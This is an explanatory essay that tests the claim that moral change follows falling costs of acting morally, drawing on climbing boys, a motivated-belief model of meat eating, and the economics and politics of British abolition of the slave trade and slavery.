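# Does moral change follow falling costs of acting morally?

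## What the claim says and how history can test it

Many people explain the major moral changes in history by saying that a society comes to condemn a practice once it can cheaply do without it. On this view, slavery fell when machines and hired workers could do the same labour, and the eating of animals will fall when factories can grow meat from cells at a competitive price. Others think that people accept the cost of giving up a practice, or look for ways to reduce it, because they have already decided that the practice is wrong. The dispute bears on how much moral argument has achieved and on what to expect of a future in which many present sacrifices may become much smaller.

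Chimney sweeping in nineteenth-century Britain is a simple example. Master sweeps sent boys, some only four years old, up chimneys to clean them, and the boys often died in accidents or of cancers caused by the soot. In 1802 the Society of Arts in London offered a prize for a machine that could do the work. According to the RSA, as the society is now called, a timber merchant named George Smart soon won it with the "scandiscope", a brush that a sweep could push up from the fireplace. *Chim-Chim-Cher-ee*, a post on the blog *Capitalism's Cradle*, describes the device as hollow wooden rods that slotted together, with a cord running through them. It was cheap and could clean all but the most crooked flues.

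Reformers founded a society in 1803 to promote such machines and gave many away, expecting the sweeps to adopt them at once. Instead, the sweeps set out to discredit them. According to *The Twenty-First Report of the Society for Superseding Climbing Boys* (1837), the masters had noticed that householders would call them less often because the machine cleaned so well, and that their profits would fall because grown men would have to work it. The report is campaign literature, but the certificate it reproduces from the Bank of England's clerk of works is hard to dismiss. The Bank had tried both methods on eleven chimneys. Boys brought down another 19 quarts of soot from six chimneys that the machine had already swept, while the machine brought down another 41½ quarts from the five that boys had swept first.

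None of this ended the use of children. Sweeps reportedly spent £1,200 fighting a bill in 1834. Parliament banned the use of boys under fourteen that year and of anyone under twenty-one in 1840, but sweeps kept sending children up chimneys until 1875, when Parliament passed a law with real enforcement powers. The London Museum's *Chimney sweeps' soot-stained past* also gives the 1875 date. By then, a cheap and better substitute had been on sale for about seventy years.

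### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The idea that moral change follows falling costs can mean three different things. The first is that a fall in cost is necessary, so no society gives up a practice until the cost of doing so is low. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this claim about factory farming. It notes that Buddhist scripture and the edicts of the Indian emperor Ashoka condemned the slaughter of animals more than two thousand years ago, but the slaughter continued. It argues that people seem unlikely to stop until laboratory-grown meat can compete on cost or plant-based meat on flavour.

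A bolder claim is that falling costs are enough to produce moral change without any separate push. *Technology, Not Thought, Drives Most Moral Development*, a post on the site Ricochet, comes close to this. It says that "morality in society is driven by what is possible" and includes child labour and women's equality among its examples. The most modest version is that lower costs only speed up a change that also has other causes. The Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to include animals in their moral concern, allows for this when it says better access to alternatives may make social change easier.

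If even one society gave up a profitable practice at great expense, that would refute the claim that falling costs are necessary for moral change. A good substitute that went unused would refute the claim that they are sufficient, and the scandiscope is a fair example. The claim that falling costs speed up moral change is compatible with both cases, so it is safer. It is also harder to test, because one would have to compare the pace of change in places where the cost fell with the pace in otherwise similar places where it did not.

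The case of the climbing boys does not refute the claim that falling costs are necessary for moral change. The RSA itself judges that the machine made the bans possible, and no ban came before it. But while the machine may have been necessary for the law, it was plainly not necessary for the belief that the practice was a disgrace, because people who already held that belief had asked for the machine. A commenter on the forum essay draws a similar distinction between two possibilities. The first is that economic circumstances may limit which moral views people can afford to act on, while argument still influences what they choose within those limits. The second is that economics may determine everything, with moral views as a by-product. The commenter argues that the essay's examples support at most the first.

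### What counts as a cost and what counts as a change

The cost of acting morally is whatever a person or a society gives up by taking the morally better option. This includes convenience, status and power as well as money. Jeremy Bentham, for example, left his essays against the criminalisation of sodomy unpublished in his lifetime because he feared ridicule. A substitute is a product or method that serves the same purpose as the contested one. It lowers the cost only to the extent that people find it an acceptable replacement in all these respects.

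The cost of acting morally is also always relative to the cost of the alternative. Suppose a bean stew sells for £4 and a beef stew for £6. A diner who chooses the beans saves £2. If the beef stew then falls to £3, the same choice costs the diner an extra £1, even though the price of the bean stew has not changed. Technical progress can therefore hinder a moral cause as easily as help it, because a cheaper bad option raises the relative cost of the good one. Progress can also make the bad option less attractive. According to Downes's summary of *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), better pistols led to a decline in duelling. The reason is presumably that they made duelling more dangerous.

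Moral change can mean a lasting shift in what people do, what the law permits or what people believe is right. These often change at different times, and sometimes in opposite directions. With the climbing boys, reformers' beliefs changed first, statutes followed thirty years later, and general practice changed last. With meat, the number of animals slaughtered has risen sharply since one of the best-known moral arguments of the last century was published. Quillette (2023) reports that people slaughtered around 15 billion animals a year when Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975 and slaughter about 77 billion now, while annual poultry production has grown from under 19 million tons to around 138 million. Part of the rise comes from population growth and part from growing wealth, because richer societies tend to eat more meat. Someone who looked only at practice would conclude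 that moral concern for animals had collapsed, the opposite of what they would conclude from the books alone.

Belief here means what a population holds to be right, whether or not it is right, so a change in belief can be for the worse. The change must also extend across a substantial part of the group. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, observe that hardly anyone would count a single person's change of heart about factory farming as moral progress. Reformers who are far ahead of their neighbours show that a belief was available, but not that society had adopted it.

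### Interests, excuses and options

The simplest way a lower cost could produce moral change is through money and politics. People who profit from a practice pay to defend it, as the master sweeps did. When a substitute reduces their profit, they have less reason to defend the practice and less money to spend on defending it. This can change the law without changing anyone's moral beliefs.

Blunden (2025) points out in *It's Only Natural!* that people who still gain from a practice need new arguments once they can no longer present it as unavoidable. Some historians have found that explicit moral defences of slavery were uncommon until the mid-eighteenth century, around the time wage labour was spreading and slavery began to look optional. If that is right, a falling cost of acting morally may at first lead people to defend a practice more vocally.

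Blunden's main subject is the excuse of necessity. Several philosophers have argued that unjust institutions survive because people take them to be natural, and that moral progress becomes possible when experience removes this illusion. Blunden calls this process denaturalization and distinguishes three senses of "natural". Calling a practice natural might mean that it cannot change, as a piglet cannot grow into a cow, that changing it would bring ruinous losses, or that it is good because nature or God ordained it. Blunden thinks the second sense fits the existing literature best, and so develops a "costs account", in which denaturalization happens when people estimate more accurately what they would lose by leaving an institution.

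A simple game shows what such an estimate is about. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 1; if both choose B, each gets *x*; if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Once they have settled on B, neither wants to move alone, and in this sense B is an institution. If a player warns that a joint move to A would be a disaster, the warning is true when *x* is 100 but false when *x* is 1, because both would then do equally well at A. Real institutions also differ in stability, meaning how many people can defect before the arrangement collapses. People can hardly work out such things from first principles, so on Blunden's account they need to see an alternative in operation. Once they have seen one, they may listen to moral criticism that they used to answer with "but we cannot live without it."

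This account has several conditions, and most of them count against a simple cost-first reading. Accurate estimates of cost change nothing unless somebody is also criticizing the practice on moral grounds. If no workable alternative exists, greater accuracy will entrench the practice. The estimate that matters is the one made by those with the power to decide, and if they stand to lose, they may refuse a change that would benefit nearly everyone else. Blunden also considers people who are too optimistic. They may abolish an institution because they wrongly expect the cost to be low, and then turn against the reform when they face the actual cost. It seems, then, that beliefs about cost can start a change, but whether it lasts depends a good deal on what the cost turns out to be.

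Blunden acknowledges that the psychological evidence for the account is thin. People migrate towards more successful groups and copy their institutions. In the late nineteenth century Ilahita, a community in New Guinea, adopted a set of rituals and norms from the Abelam, a neighbouring people whose military success its elders admired. This suggests that people compare the benefits of different ways of life. But the elders wanted military strength, so their example does not show whether such comparisons weaken moral beliefs.

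Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, cast the net wider and list six ways in which technology alters moral belief and practice:

1. It changes the options people have. Mechanical ventilators allowed doctors to preserve organs after a patient's brain had stopped working, which raised a new question about donation and led to a new definition of death.
2. It changes the costs of a decision, upwards as well as downwards. Anonymous online comment made rudeness cheap, while camera phones made it riskier for a girl in a strict religious community to break its rules.
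3. It makes new relationships possible, for example between people who live far apart.
4. It changes what people in a relationship expect of each other. Since the mobile phone, anyone who cannot be reached may have to explain why.
5. It changes the balance of power. Car buyers who could compare prices online no longer depended on the salesman's word.
6. It changes perception. Ultrasound images encouraged expectant parents to see the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient.

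Strictly, the cost claim covers only changes in decision costs, but a new option often has the same effect, since an option that did not exist had in effect an unlimited cost. Ultrasound changed how people saw a moral question without reducing any sacrifice. Historians who find that a new technology appeared shortly before a moral change have therefore not yet shown that a fall in cost contributed to it.

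### A model of convenient belief

Lower costs might also change beliefs directly, by removing a reason for self-deception. Economists and psychologists call a belief motivated when people hold it partly because it spares them guilt or loss. *An economic model of the meat paradox* (Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich, 2020) models this formally. The paradox is that most people care about animals but still eat them. In one American poll the paper cites, two-thirds of respondents agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering should be as important as a person's.

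In the model a consumer chooses a quantity of meat, *c*, so as to maximise

U(c) − p·c − ω·x·c

Here U(c) is the enjoyment of eating c units of meat, p is the price per unit, ω is the consumer's proneness to guilt, and x is the harm the consumer believes each unit does to animals. The consumer's best choice, c\*, is the quantity at which the enjoyment of one more unit equals p + ω·x. Guilt works like a tax on top of the price, but the consumer has some control over the rate because x is a belief.

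Hestermann and colleagues model that control as a game between two stages of the same person. The earlier self receives evidence that farming does great harm and can either pass it on or suppress it, with some psychological strain. The later self then decides what to eat. Because it knows the earlier self may have suppressed bad news, it does not fully trust good news, which limits self-deception but does not rule it out.

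How much is it worth to suppress the evidence? Guilt attaches to every unit eaten, so a reduction of ε in the believed harm saves ω·ε on each unit, or ω·c\*·ε in all. (For a small ε one can ignore the adjustment in quantity, because the consumer was already at the best quantity and gains almost nothing by moving slightly away from it.) Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024), in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, add a weight. Their consumer cares to the degree k about choosing rightly in the light of the true harm, and to the degree 1 − k about feeling good. Believing the harm to be smaller by ε is then worth

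(1 − k)·ω·c\*·ε

The letter k has another meaning in Hestermann and colleagues' paper, where it stands for the psychic cost of denial.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 − k is 0.5, ω is 0.2 and ε is 1, and that the number of meals is fixed. Self-deception is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 1.0 to someone who eats ten meat meals a week, and 0.2 to someone who eats two. If ignoring the evidence takes a fixed effort of 0.5, only people who eats more than five meat meals a week gain by making that effort, so the heavy eater gains and the light eater does not. The two may see the same film about a slaughterhouse and have equally sensitive consciences, but come away with different beliefs about what it showed.

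Freitas-Groff and colleagues then introduce a morally harmless substitute, and treat its arrival as a fall in price from a prohibitive level to an affordable one. If consumers replace some of their meat with it, c\* falls. Self-deception then becomes less valuable to them, and they become more willing to admit what they would rather not have known. The substitute affects beliefs only through c\*, so one that nobody uses or expects to use should leave beliefs unchanged. If the model is right, beliefs should therefore shift after people take up a substitute, not after its invention.

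Three further results bear on the historical cases. First, higher meat prices lead to less denial and more realism, so a price rise cuts consumption both directly and through belief. Second, making people feel guiltier can increase denial if their demand is so rigid that they will go on eating roughly as much as before, because they then have more guilt to escape and don't intend to escape it by eating less. A good substitute presumably makes demand less rigid, in which case moral pressure and falling cost would reinforce each other, and it would be hard to attribute a change to just one of them. Third, when people also care about the total amount of meat that society eats, the same population can settle into either collective denial or collective realism. If so, beliefs could stay the same through a long decline in cost and then change quickly.

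The evidence supports the first link in this chain better than the later ones. In a survey of 3,054 people that Nicolas Treich presented at the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, participants underestimated the suffering of farm animals, and those who ate more meat underestimated it more. Causation could run either way, since people who think animals suffer little have less reason to avoid meat. But two experiments reviewed by Hestermann and colleagues show that eating, or the thought of it, can change beliefs about animals. In one, people who expected to eat beef in a few minutes rated the mental capacities of cows lower than did people who expected to eat apple. In the other, readers who learned that a tree kangaroo was commonly eaten thought it less capable of suffering. Neither experiment varied the price of meat or offered a substitute, and when Freitas-Groff and colleagues told Americans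 about cultured meat, average moral concern fell.

Motivated belief and the excuse of necessity are easy to confuse, but different events should change people's minds in each case. If people deceive themselves to escape guilt, their beliefs should change when they themselves stop depending on the practice. Seeing a neighbouring country manage without it may be enough for people who sincerely think the practice indispensable. If moral change comes from weakened interests instead, beliefs need not change in either way, and the evidence would be a lobby running out of money or members.

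### Which came first

Even a clear association between cheap substitutes and moral change fits at least three explanations. On the cost-first account, the cost falls for independent reasons, perhaps because an inventor wanted to make money, and this causes moral change. On the conviction-first account, people become convinced that a practice is wrong, and then either bear the cost of giving it up or find a way to lower it. The cases where they lower it matter most here, because the cheap substitute is then a result of moral pressure. Economists call this induced innovation, a term that also covers inventions prompted by laws or prices. Smart's chimney-sweeping machine, for example, was a response to a prize offered by reformers who wanted to spare climbing boys. The replacement of refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer may be a much larger example. A history of chimney sweeping that begins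 in 1803 would show a substitute followed by a law, but miss the earlier campaign that produced both.

The remaining explanation is that falling costs and moral change share a cause. Economic growth might make substitutes cheaper and, separately, make people more generous. Rehren and Blunden mention one theory of this type, on which moral attitudes adapt to safer surroundings with less disease. In a society that is becoming richer and healthier, cheap machines and humane opinions would then appear together without either producing the other. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* runs into this problem when it charts human rights against national income per person. The two rise together, but the paper concedes that industrialisation or Western culture might cause both, and that the direction of any causal link is unclear.

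Rehren and Blunden criticize a different explanation, that people reason their way to better moral beliefs, and conclude that nobody yet knows whether it is true. Their standards apply equally to the claim about falling costs. They distinguish evidence that a mechanism works in general from evidence that it worked in a particular historical episode, and they doubt that laboratory findings carry over to historical episodes. The beef-and-apple experiment is evidence of the general kind, and it is far removed from a change in national opinion over fifty years. They also ask how much of a change a cause must explain to be important. Moral reasoning might be an important cause of the decline in hostility to gay people if it produced a tenth of that decline, but not if it produced half of one per cent. Writers who say that technology "drives" moral change rarely say how much of the change it explains.

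Another of their distinctions helps the conviction-first side. Reasoning may change many minds directly, or it may change a few, whose views then spread through law, prestige and conformity. A conviction-first history can therefore be true even if most people never followed the argument. The climbing boys' society did not need to convert every householder in London, because it had the King as its patron and a bishop as its president, and it looked for customers among noblemen, banks and fire insurance offices.

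### Four tests

Historical cases cannot settle these questions as an experiment would, but four tests can narrow the possible answers. The first is timing. If belief or law moved while the substitute was still expensive or unknown, a fall in cost did not start that movement, though it may have contributed later. The test requires separate dates for changes in practice, law and belief, and the date when the substitute came into real use at a tolerable price, for which patent dates are a poor guide. The test is weaker where people act on expectations. A parliament may ban something because its members foresee a cheap replacement, so the ban comes before the fall in cost that made it acceptable. The evidence therefore includes what legislators said about future costs.

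It also matters who bore the cost, because an average for a whole society can hide the costs to the people who decide the outcome. The scandiscope was cheap for householders and expensive for master sweeps, and for thirty years the sweeps' losses counted for more in Parliament than the householders' convenience. The climbing boys, who were the victims, had reason to want the practice ended with or without a cheap brush. The costs that keep a practice going are those that ending it would impose on the people who benefit from it or tolerate it, above all those with power. If these people gave up something valuable and had no substitute, the case counts against the cost-first account. If they lost nothing, or if others bore the loss, the case is at least consistent with it.

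A historical test also has to establish whether people's beliefs changed along with their practice. People may abandon a practice because something better came along, without ever thinking it wrong, as when they replaced horse-drawn carriages with cars. Such cases support the idea that cost governs behaviour, which few would dispute, but they are little evidence about moral change. It would be a sign of changed belief if people condemned the practice where it was still profitable, refused it when it was the cheaper choice, or extended the objection to similar practices that had no substitute. Condemnation that begins only after the practice has disappeared is weaker evidence, because by then people give up nothing by condemning it.

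The most revealing test is whether beliefs change back when the cost of acting on them rises again. If people hold a belief because acting on it has come to cost them little, then a shortage, a failed substitute or a newly profitable use of the old practice should bring back the excuses for that practice. In Hestermann and colleagues' model, for example, a fall in the price of meat should restore the denial that a rise had removed. If a belief survives the return of the cost, something else now supports it, but low cost may still be why people first adopted it. Blunden notes that people often follow the norms they grew up with for their own sake and punish those who break them, so a belief adopted for convenience can become a conviction within a generation. History rarely offers this test, because substitutes that have become cheap seldom become expensive again.

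## Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery

In 1807 Parliament banned British ships from carrying enslaved Africans across the Atlantic and closed Britain's Caribbean colonies to new captives. In 1833 it passed a law to free the roughly 800,000 people still enslaved in the colonies, but they had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until a further campaign ended that arrangement in 1838. Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave trade. Its navy seized foreign slave ships and its diplomats bribed or threatened foreign governments, until Cuba, the last large importer, banned the trade in 1867.

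The movement against the slave trade began in the 1780s, just as James Watt's steam engines were starting to drive machinery. Historians have argued for some eighty years about versions of the claim that industry had made slavery unnecessary, and in doing so have produced unusually detailed estimates of what abolition cost.

### Williams and the sugar islands

The historian Eric Williams gave the economic explanation its classic form in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery were one of the main sources of capital for the Industrial Revolution (Burnard 2020, *Slavery and Industrialization*). In his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence in 1783, or perhaps from as early as 1763. Their planters relied on a protected British market, while the new industrialists cared more about selling abroad and came to see the planters' monopoly as a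 nuisance. Williams wrote that "the capitalists had first encouraged West Indian slavery and then helped to destroy it".

According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* credits the abolitionists with one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time, but attributes abolition mainly to overproduction: "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition; overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation." In this account, the fall in cost came first and did not require a substitute for slavery. Giving up slavery had become cheap because the colonies had lost much of their value to the people who mattered in British politics.

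If Williams was right, the West Indies should have been losing value before 1807. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977, reissued 2010) tested this with overseas trade statistics, which Williams had also relied on. Trade between Britain and the islands grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s, and its long decline began well after the ban. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), put that peak at 21 per cent. They add that British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06 and that British ships had carried 52 per cent of the captives taken across the Atlantic since 1791, and both shares were rising. Wartime conquests had also given Britain fertile new land in Trinidad and Guiana, and its navy might have secured it a near-monopoly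 of the slave trade.

By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent. David Eltis's *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987) attributes much of the fall to abolition. In most of the Caribbean the enslaved population shrank unless planters kept importing captives. Between 1807 and 1834 the decline was 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and 25.3 per cent in the new sugar colonies. The government also restricted the movement of slaves from the crowded older islands to better land. British production costs rose while planters in Cuba and Brazil went on buying Africans. In the 35 years after the slave-trade ban, British West Indian sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, and output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

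Williams was therefore right that the islands declined, but he seems to have mistaken an effect of abolition for its cause. By 1833 the colonies were a smaller part of the British economy, so emancipation would cost the country less than it would have a generation earlier, partly because reformers had already cut off the supply of captives. The sacrifice was still considerable, since the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until Parliament abolished slavery.

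Other parts of Williams's argument have held up better. Burnard finds Williams especially persuasive on the years from 1688 to 1763, when every section of British society backed the planters without reservation. A group of American historians has revived the broader claim that slavery was central to the growth of capitalism, although Eltis and Stanley Engerman rejected the idea that Britain needed slavery to industrialise in a 2000 article. Burnard also reports David Ryden's finding that the sugar economy did badly around 1805–07, which significantly affected the politics of the ban. That slump may help explain why the bill passed when it did, but it cannot explain why hundreds of thousands of people had petitioned for abolition fifteen years before.

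Many contemporaries believed that the West Indies were in decline, and the review essay points out that neither Drescher nor his supporters have explained this belief. Perhaps the troubles of old colonies such as Barbados shaped people's picture of the whole region. If members of Parliament shared that picture, they may have underestimated the cost of abolition, and on Blunden's account, moral change depends on people's estimates of cost. But the planters and merchants were always eager to publicise the likely losses, and Kaufmann and Pape find that disinterested members of the elite were usually too pessimistic.

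### Did machines replace slaves?

Mouhot (2011), in *Past connections and present similarities in slave ownership and fossil fuel usage*, argues that steam and abolition were connected, but rejects a simpler version of the cost claim, in which steam engines took over the slaves' work. The places that industrialised first did not rely on slaves, and the machines of the time could not do most of what slaves did. Where steam did reach the plantations, it often strengthened slavery. Steam-powered sugar mills, for example, made slaves in Cuba more productive. Britain's steam-powered textile mills also created a huge market for cotton from the American South.

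Mouhot thinks steam engines mattered mainly because people who had seen them pump, spin and haul could imagine a future in which nobody had to do such work under the whip. Some direct evidence supports this. In 1789 an activist in contact with William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, proposed a subscription to buy steam engines that would replace slaves. Some manufacturers who opposed slavery supplied engines to West Indian plantations, and observers later reported that night work had almost disappeared in some colonies. But in the range of parliamentary debates Mouhot checked, abolitionists do not seem to have argued from machinery at all. Most of the remarks Mouhot quotes about engines replacing human labour date from the 1820s or later, years after the slave trade became illegal.

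Steam might also have helped more indirectly. Mouhot suggests that people who ate better and lived longer became more sensitive to the suffering of others, which would make industrial growth a cause of both cheap power and humane opinion. Mouhot concludes that steam power was "a major facilitating condition and might have been a necessary one", but the evidence that it made abolition easier is much better than the evidence that it was necessary.

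Rönnbäck (2014) objects in *Slave ownership and fossil fuel usage* that a shortage of energy does not explain why planters in the Americas wanted slaves, because the Americas had abundant land, and with it abundant wood and water power. Economic historians usually explain American slavery by land and labour. Where land is plentiful, free people can farm for themselves, so a landowner must offer high wages to attract them, and coercion becomes a way to get labour cheaply. Rönnbäck also doubts that the idea of machines replacing slaves was widespread.

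Mouhot and Rönnbäck also disagree about what would happen if energy became scarce again. Mouhot cites Nazi Germany's use of forced labour as a case in which bonded labour returned under such pressure. Rönnbäck compared present-day countries and found no sign that those with low energy production have more slavery, although the estimates of modern slavery are very rough.

### What abolition cost

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count a policy as such an effort only if it harms the country's material interests on balance and its strongest supporters bear some of the loss. They estimate that the campaign cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The table lists the items in their estimate, with an added column for the type of cost.

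| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average (%) | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 | Money spent |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | Money spent |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Revenue forgone |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Trade forgone |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Trade forgone |
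| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Trade forgone |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 | Trade forgone |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Higher prices |
| Total as printed | 1.78 | |

These items add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The difference of 0.17 equals the figure for reduced exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape do not explain the difference, but they may have left that line out of the total because the goods British merchants sold in West Africa overlap with the supplies to slave traders in the line above. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument.

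More importantly, about three-quarters of the cost, whichever total one uses, is trade that Britain would have had if it had carried on with slavery, so its size depends on what would have happened without abolition. Britain spent only 0.14 per cent of national income a year on suppression and compensation. A hypothetical Liverpool merchant who made £1,000 a year from slaving and £800 a year from the best legal trade available after 1807 would have lost £200 a year to the ban, not £1,000. A national estimate has to allow for millions of such adjustments and for how fast the slave trade would have grown, but Kaufmann and Pape do not explain in the article how they did so.

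Their comparison with foreign aid has the same problem. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied aid between 1975 and 1996. Aid is money spent, so the comparable British figure is 0.14 per cent, not 1.78.

According to the historian Alan Lester, campaigners for a memorial to the West Africa Squadron, the navy's main anti-slavery force, claimed that the squadron alone took 2 per cent of national income and half the naval budget. In fact the whole suppression effort took 0.05 per cent of national income. Lester quotes Eltis's estimate that even at its peak in the mid-1840s, the work occupied about 15 per cent of British warships in commission and nearly 10 per cent of naval manpower. The campaigners also cited Eltis's remark that Britain spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned from the slave trade in an equal period before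 1807. But Eltis was comparing absolute sums, and the earlier profits were a larger share of a smaller economy. Britons had also been making such profits for some two hundred years.

Still, abolition was not cheap. Eltis argues, without relying on this table, that with a free trade in slaves Britons would probably have paid considerably less for sugar, coffee and cotton goods and sold more manufactures to plantation economies. He writes that if national income had been all that mattered, Britain would have done better to station its African squadron off Texas and protect slave smugglers. Some of the losses are fairly well documented. From 1835 to 1846 British consumers paid an extra £5 million to £5.5 million a year because import duties protected sugar grown by free workers in British colonies.

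Some 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Richard Gehrmann, reviewing a naval history of the patrols, puts the number of sailors who died at just over 1,500. The larger figure also includes soldiers in West African garrisons, officials and members of expeditions inland.

Compensation looks small in the table partly because the table averages it over sixty years. The £20 million that Parliament voted in 1833 equalled about 5 per cent of a year's national income, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and the government finished paying off the resulting debt only in 2015. All of the money went to slave owners, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person, but the upper-class members who still dominated Parliament did not want to set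 a precedent against private property.

Compensation reduced the slave owners' losses and so weakened their reason to resist abolition, somewhat as a good substitute does for users of a contested product. The cost to the country did not fall, because taxpayers bore what the owners were spared. The cost of acting morally fell for the people best placed to obstruct the reform because Parliament had already decided to go ahead with it.

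### From disapproval to action

Kaufmann and Pape write that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons had long thought slavery wrong, yet no substantial group pressed for action against the slave trade or colonial slavery before the early 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who wrote *Moral Capital* about the origins of the British abolition movement, told the magazine Asterisk that it is normal for people to hold a value without acting on it. People who learned about the slave trade were often horrified but did nothing, much as many people today dislike what they know about meat production but still eat meat.

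Brown points to politics, rather than a fall in the cost of acting, to explain why people who disapproved of slavery began to act against it. As long as the British Empire was united, nearly everyone except the enslaved gained from keeping quiet about slavery. The quarrel with the American colonies ended that silence, because American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American slaveholders. Brown claims only that the American Revolution created the conditions for the antislavery movement, not that it caused it. The movement arose while the slave trade was flourishing.

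Brown also stresses that events could easily have gone differently. In Brown's view, slavery might have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industrialisation, and the British movement would have taken another form if Thomas Clarkson, its most important organiser, had died of smallpox at six. Brown admits that these claims cannot be tested, but they count against the idea that a modern economy was bound to produce abolition.

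Kaufmann and Pape ask why the activists were willing to accept losses. The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the established Church of England and suffered legal disadvantages for it. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the church hierarchy as parts of one corrupt order, and ending slavery as part of reforming England. Many also believed that God punished nations for their sins, and the loss of the American colonies looked like a warning. Someone who expects divine punishment has a strong reason to accept more expensive sugar. If that punishment counted as a cost of keeping slaves, greater than the cost of abolition, then every conviction would count as a cost, and no evidence could distinguish the cost-first account from its rival.

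The petitions show that many people beyond a few preachers were willing to accept economic losses to end the slave trade. In 1791–92 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade with about 390,000 signatures, equivalent to nearly a fifth of all adult men. Two years earlier, 769 cutlers in Sheffield had petitioned for abolition even though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. Their petition is strong evidence that people condemned a practice from which they still profited.

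Popular feeling alone could not change the law, because most people had no vote. Wilberforce could count on about thirty committed members of the House of Commons, and the West India interest could count on a similar number. The outcome depended on politicians who cared more about other things. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a governing party takes on the costs of a moral cause to gain legitimacy, though the activists can offer it little on other issues.

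Conservatives under pressure to reform could concede abolition more easily than wider voting rights or equal rights for Catholics, because its effects would fall mainly overseas. The French Revolution then frightened them out of conceding anything, and abolition bills failed repeatedly until Prime Minister William Pitt died in 1806 and a new government took office. The sugar colonies became more valuable during that delay, so the national cost of abolition rose as Parliament came closer to accepting it.

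Emancipation followed a similar course. The electoral reform of 1832 raised Dissenters' share of voters to about 21 per cent, and anti-slavery societies made candidates pledge to support emancipation. Enslaved people in Jamaica had rebelled in 1831, and the planters' militias disgusted much of the British public by killing hundreds of black people and burning chapels. In May 1833 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures reached Parliament.

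This history is consistent with a narrower cost-first account. Abolition was expensive for the country, but it required less sacrifice from the politicians who granted it than many other reforms would have, and it brought them some credit. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that a reforming wing of the ruling class, humiliated by defeat in America, came to see abolition as a suitable aim of imperial policy. By 1807 they also knew that the United States was about to ban slave imports, and they did not want it to get the moral credit. Lester goes further and reads Kaufmann and Pape's analysis as showing that the humanitarianism was self-interested. That seems too strong. Politicians may have gained votes and prestige from abolition, but they gained them because a large part of the public already wanted it.

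Some historians have traced that public feeling to capitalism. In 1985 Thomas Haskell proposed that markets taught people new habits of mind by requiring merchants to keep promises and follow the distant consequences of their actions. People who acquired these habits could then see their own part in the suffering of slaves an ocean away and believe they could do something about it. On this view, economic change produced moral change by changing how people saw their part in slavery, without lowering the cost of giving it up.

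Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, replies that slave traders were among the most sophisticated market operators of their time, yet none joined the abolitionists. The movement began among the Quakers, a Dissenting group, where the early campaigners were religious reformers fairly detached from business, and many of the wealthy merchants followed only under pressure. Stamatov also notes that a general feeling of humanity would have been compatible with milder measures, such as rules for better treatment on slave ships, but the abolitionists insisted on a complete ban.

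The example of the slave traders is weaker evidence against Haskell's theory than it seems. They had the most to gain from not thinking about the trade's victims, so motivated belief could have cancelled out whatever they had learned from the market. If so, the theory still needs evidence that commerce made other people in business more humane, and the Quaker history does not provide it.

Eltis links the change in British attitudes to forced labour to the growth of the home market. In the seventeenth and much of the eighteenth century, British writers defended forced labour even at home, and Bishop Berkeley was among those who wanted to enslave beggars. As the home market grew, employers noticed that workers who could spend their wages on sugar or tobacco worked harder and bought more goods. Coercion then began to seem backward. This might explain why so few British employers defended slavery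 on principle, but it does not explain why people worked to end it in colonies where it was still profitable.

### When the cost became visible

Free workers produced sugar at a higher cost than slaves had, contrary to reformers' hopes. Former slaves avoided the plantations' harsh conditions when they could, and planters turned to indentured workers, mostly from India, bound by contract for a period of years. Indentured labour came after the ban and never made the British colonies competitive again, as their sugar remained more expensive than the slave-grown sugar of Cuba and Brazil. Because people had already committed themselves to abolition, the higher cost was a rough test of whether they would abandon a belief when it became expensive.

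The British public accepted higher sugar prices for eleven years, but not indefinitely. In 1841 the government proposed to end the extra duties on foreign sugar, which would have let in sugar grown by slaves. Most abolitionists chose expensive sugar over free trade, 33 members deserted the government, and it fell. Five years later Parliament equalised the duties. British consumers bought the cheaper sugar, demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba jumped, and by the late 1840s exports of captives from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 a year, close to the highest level ever.

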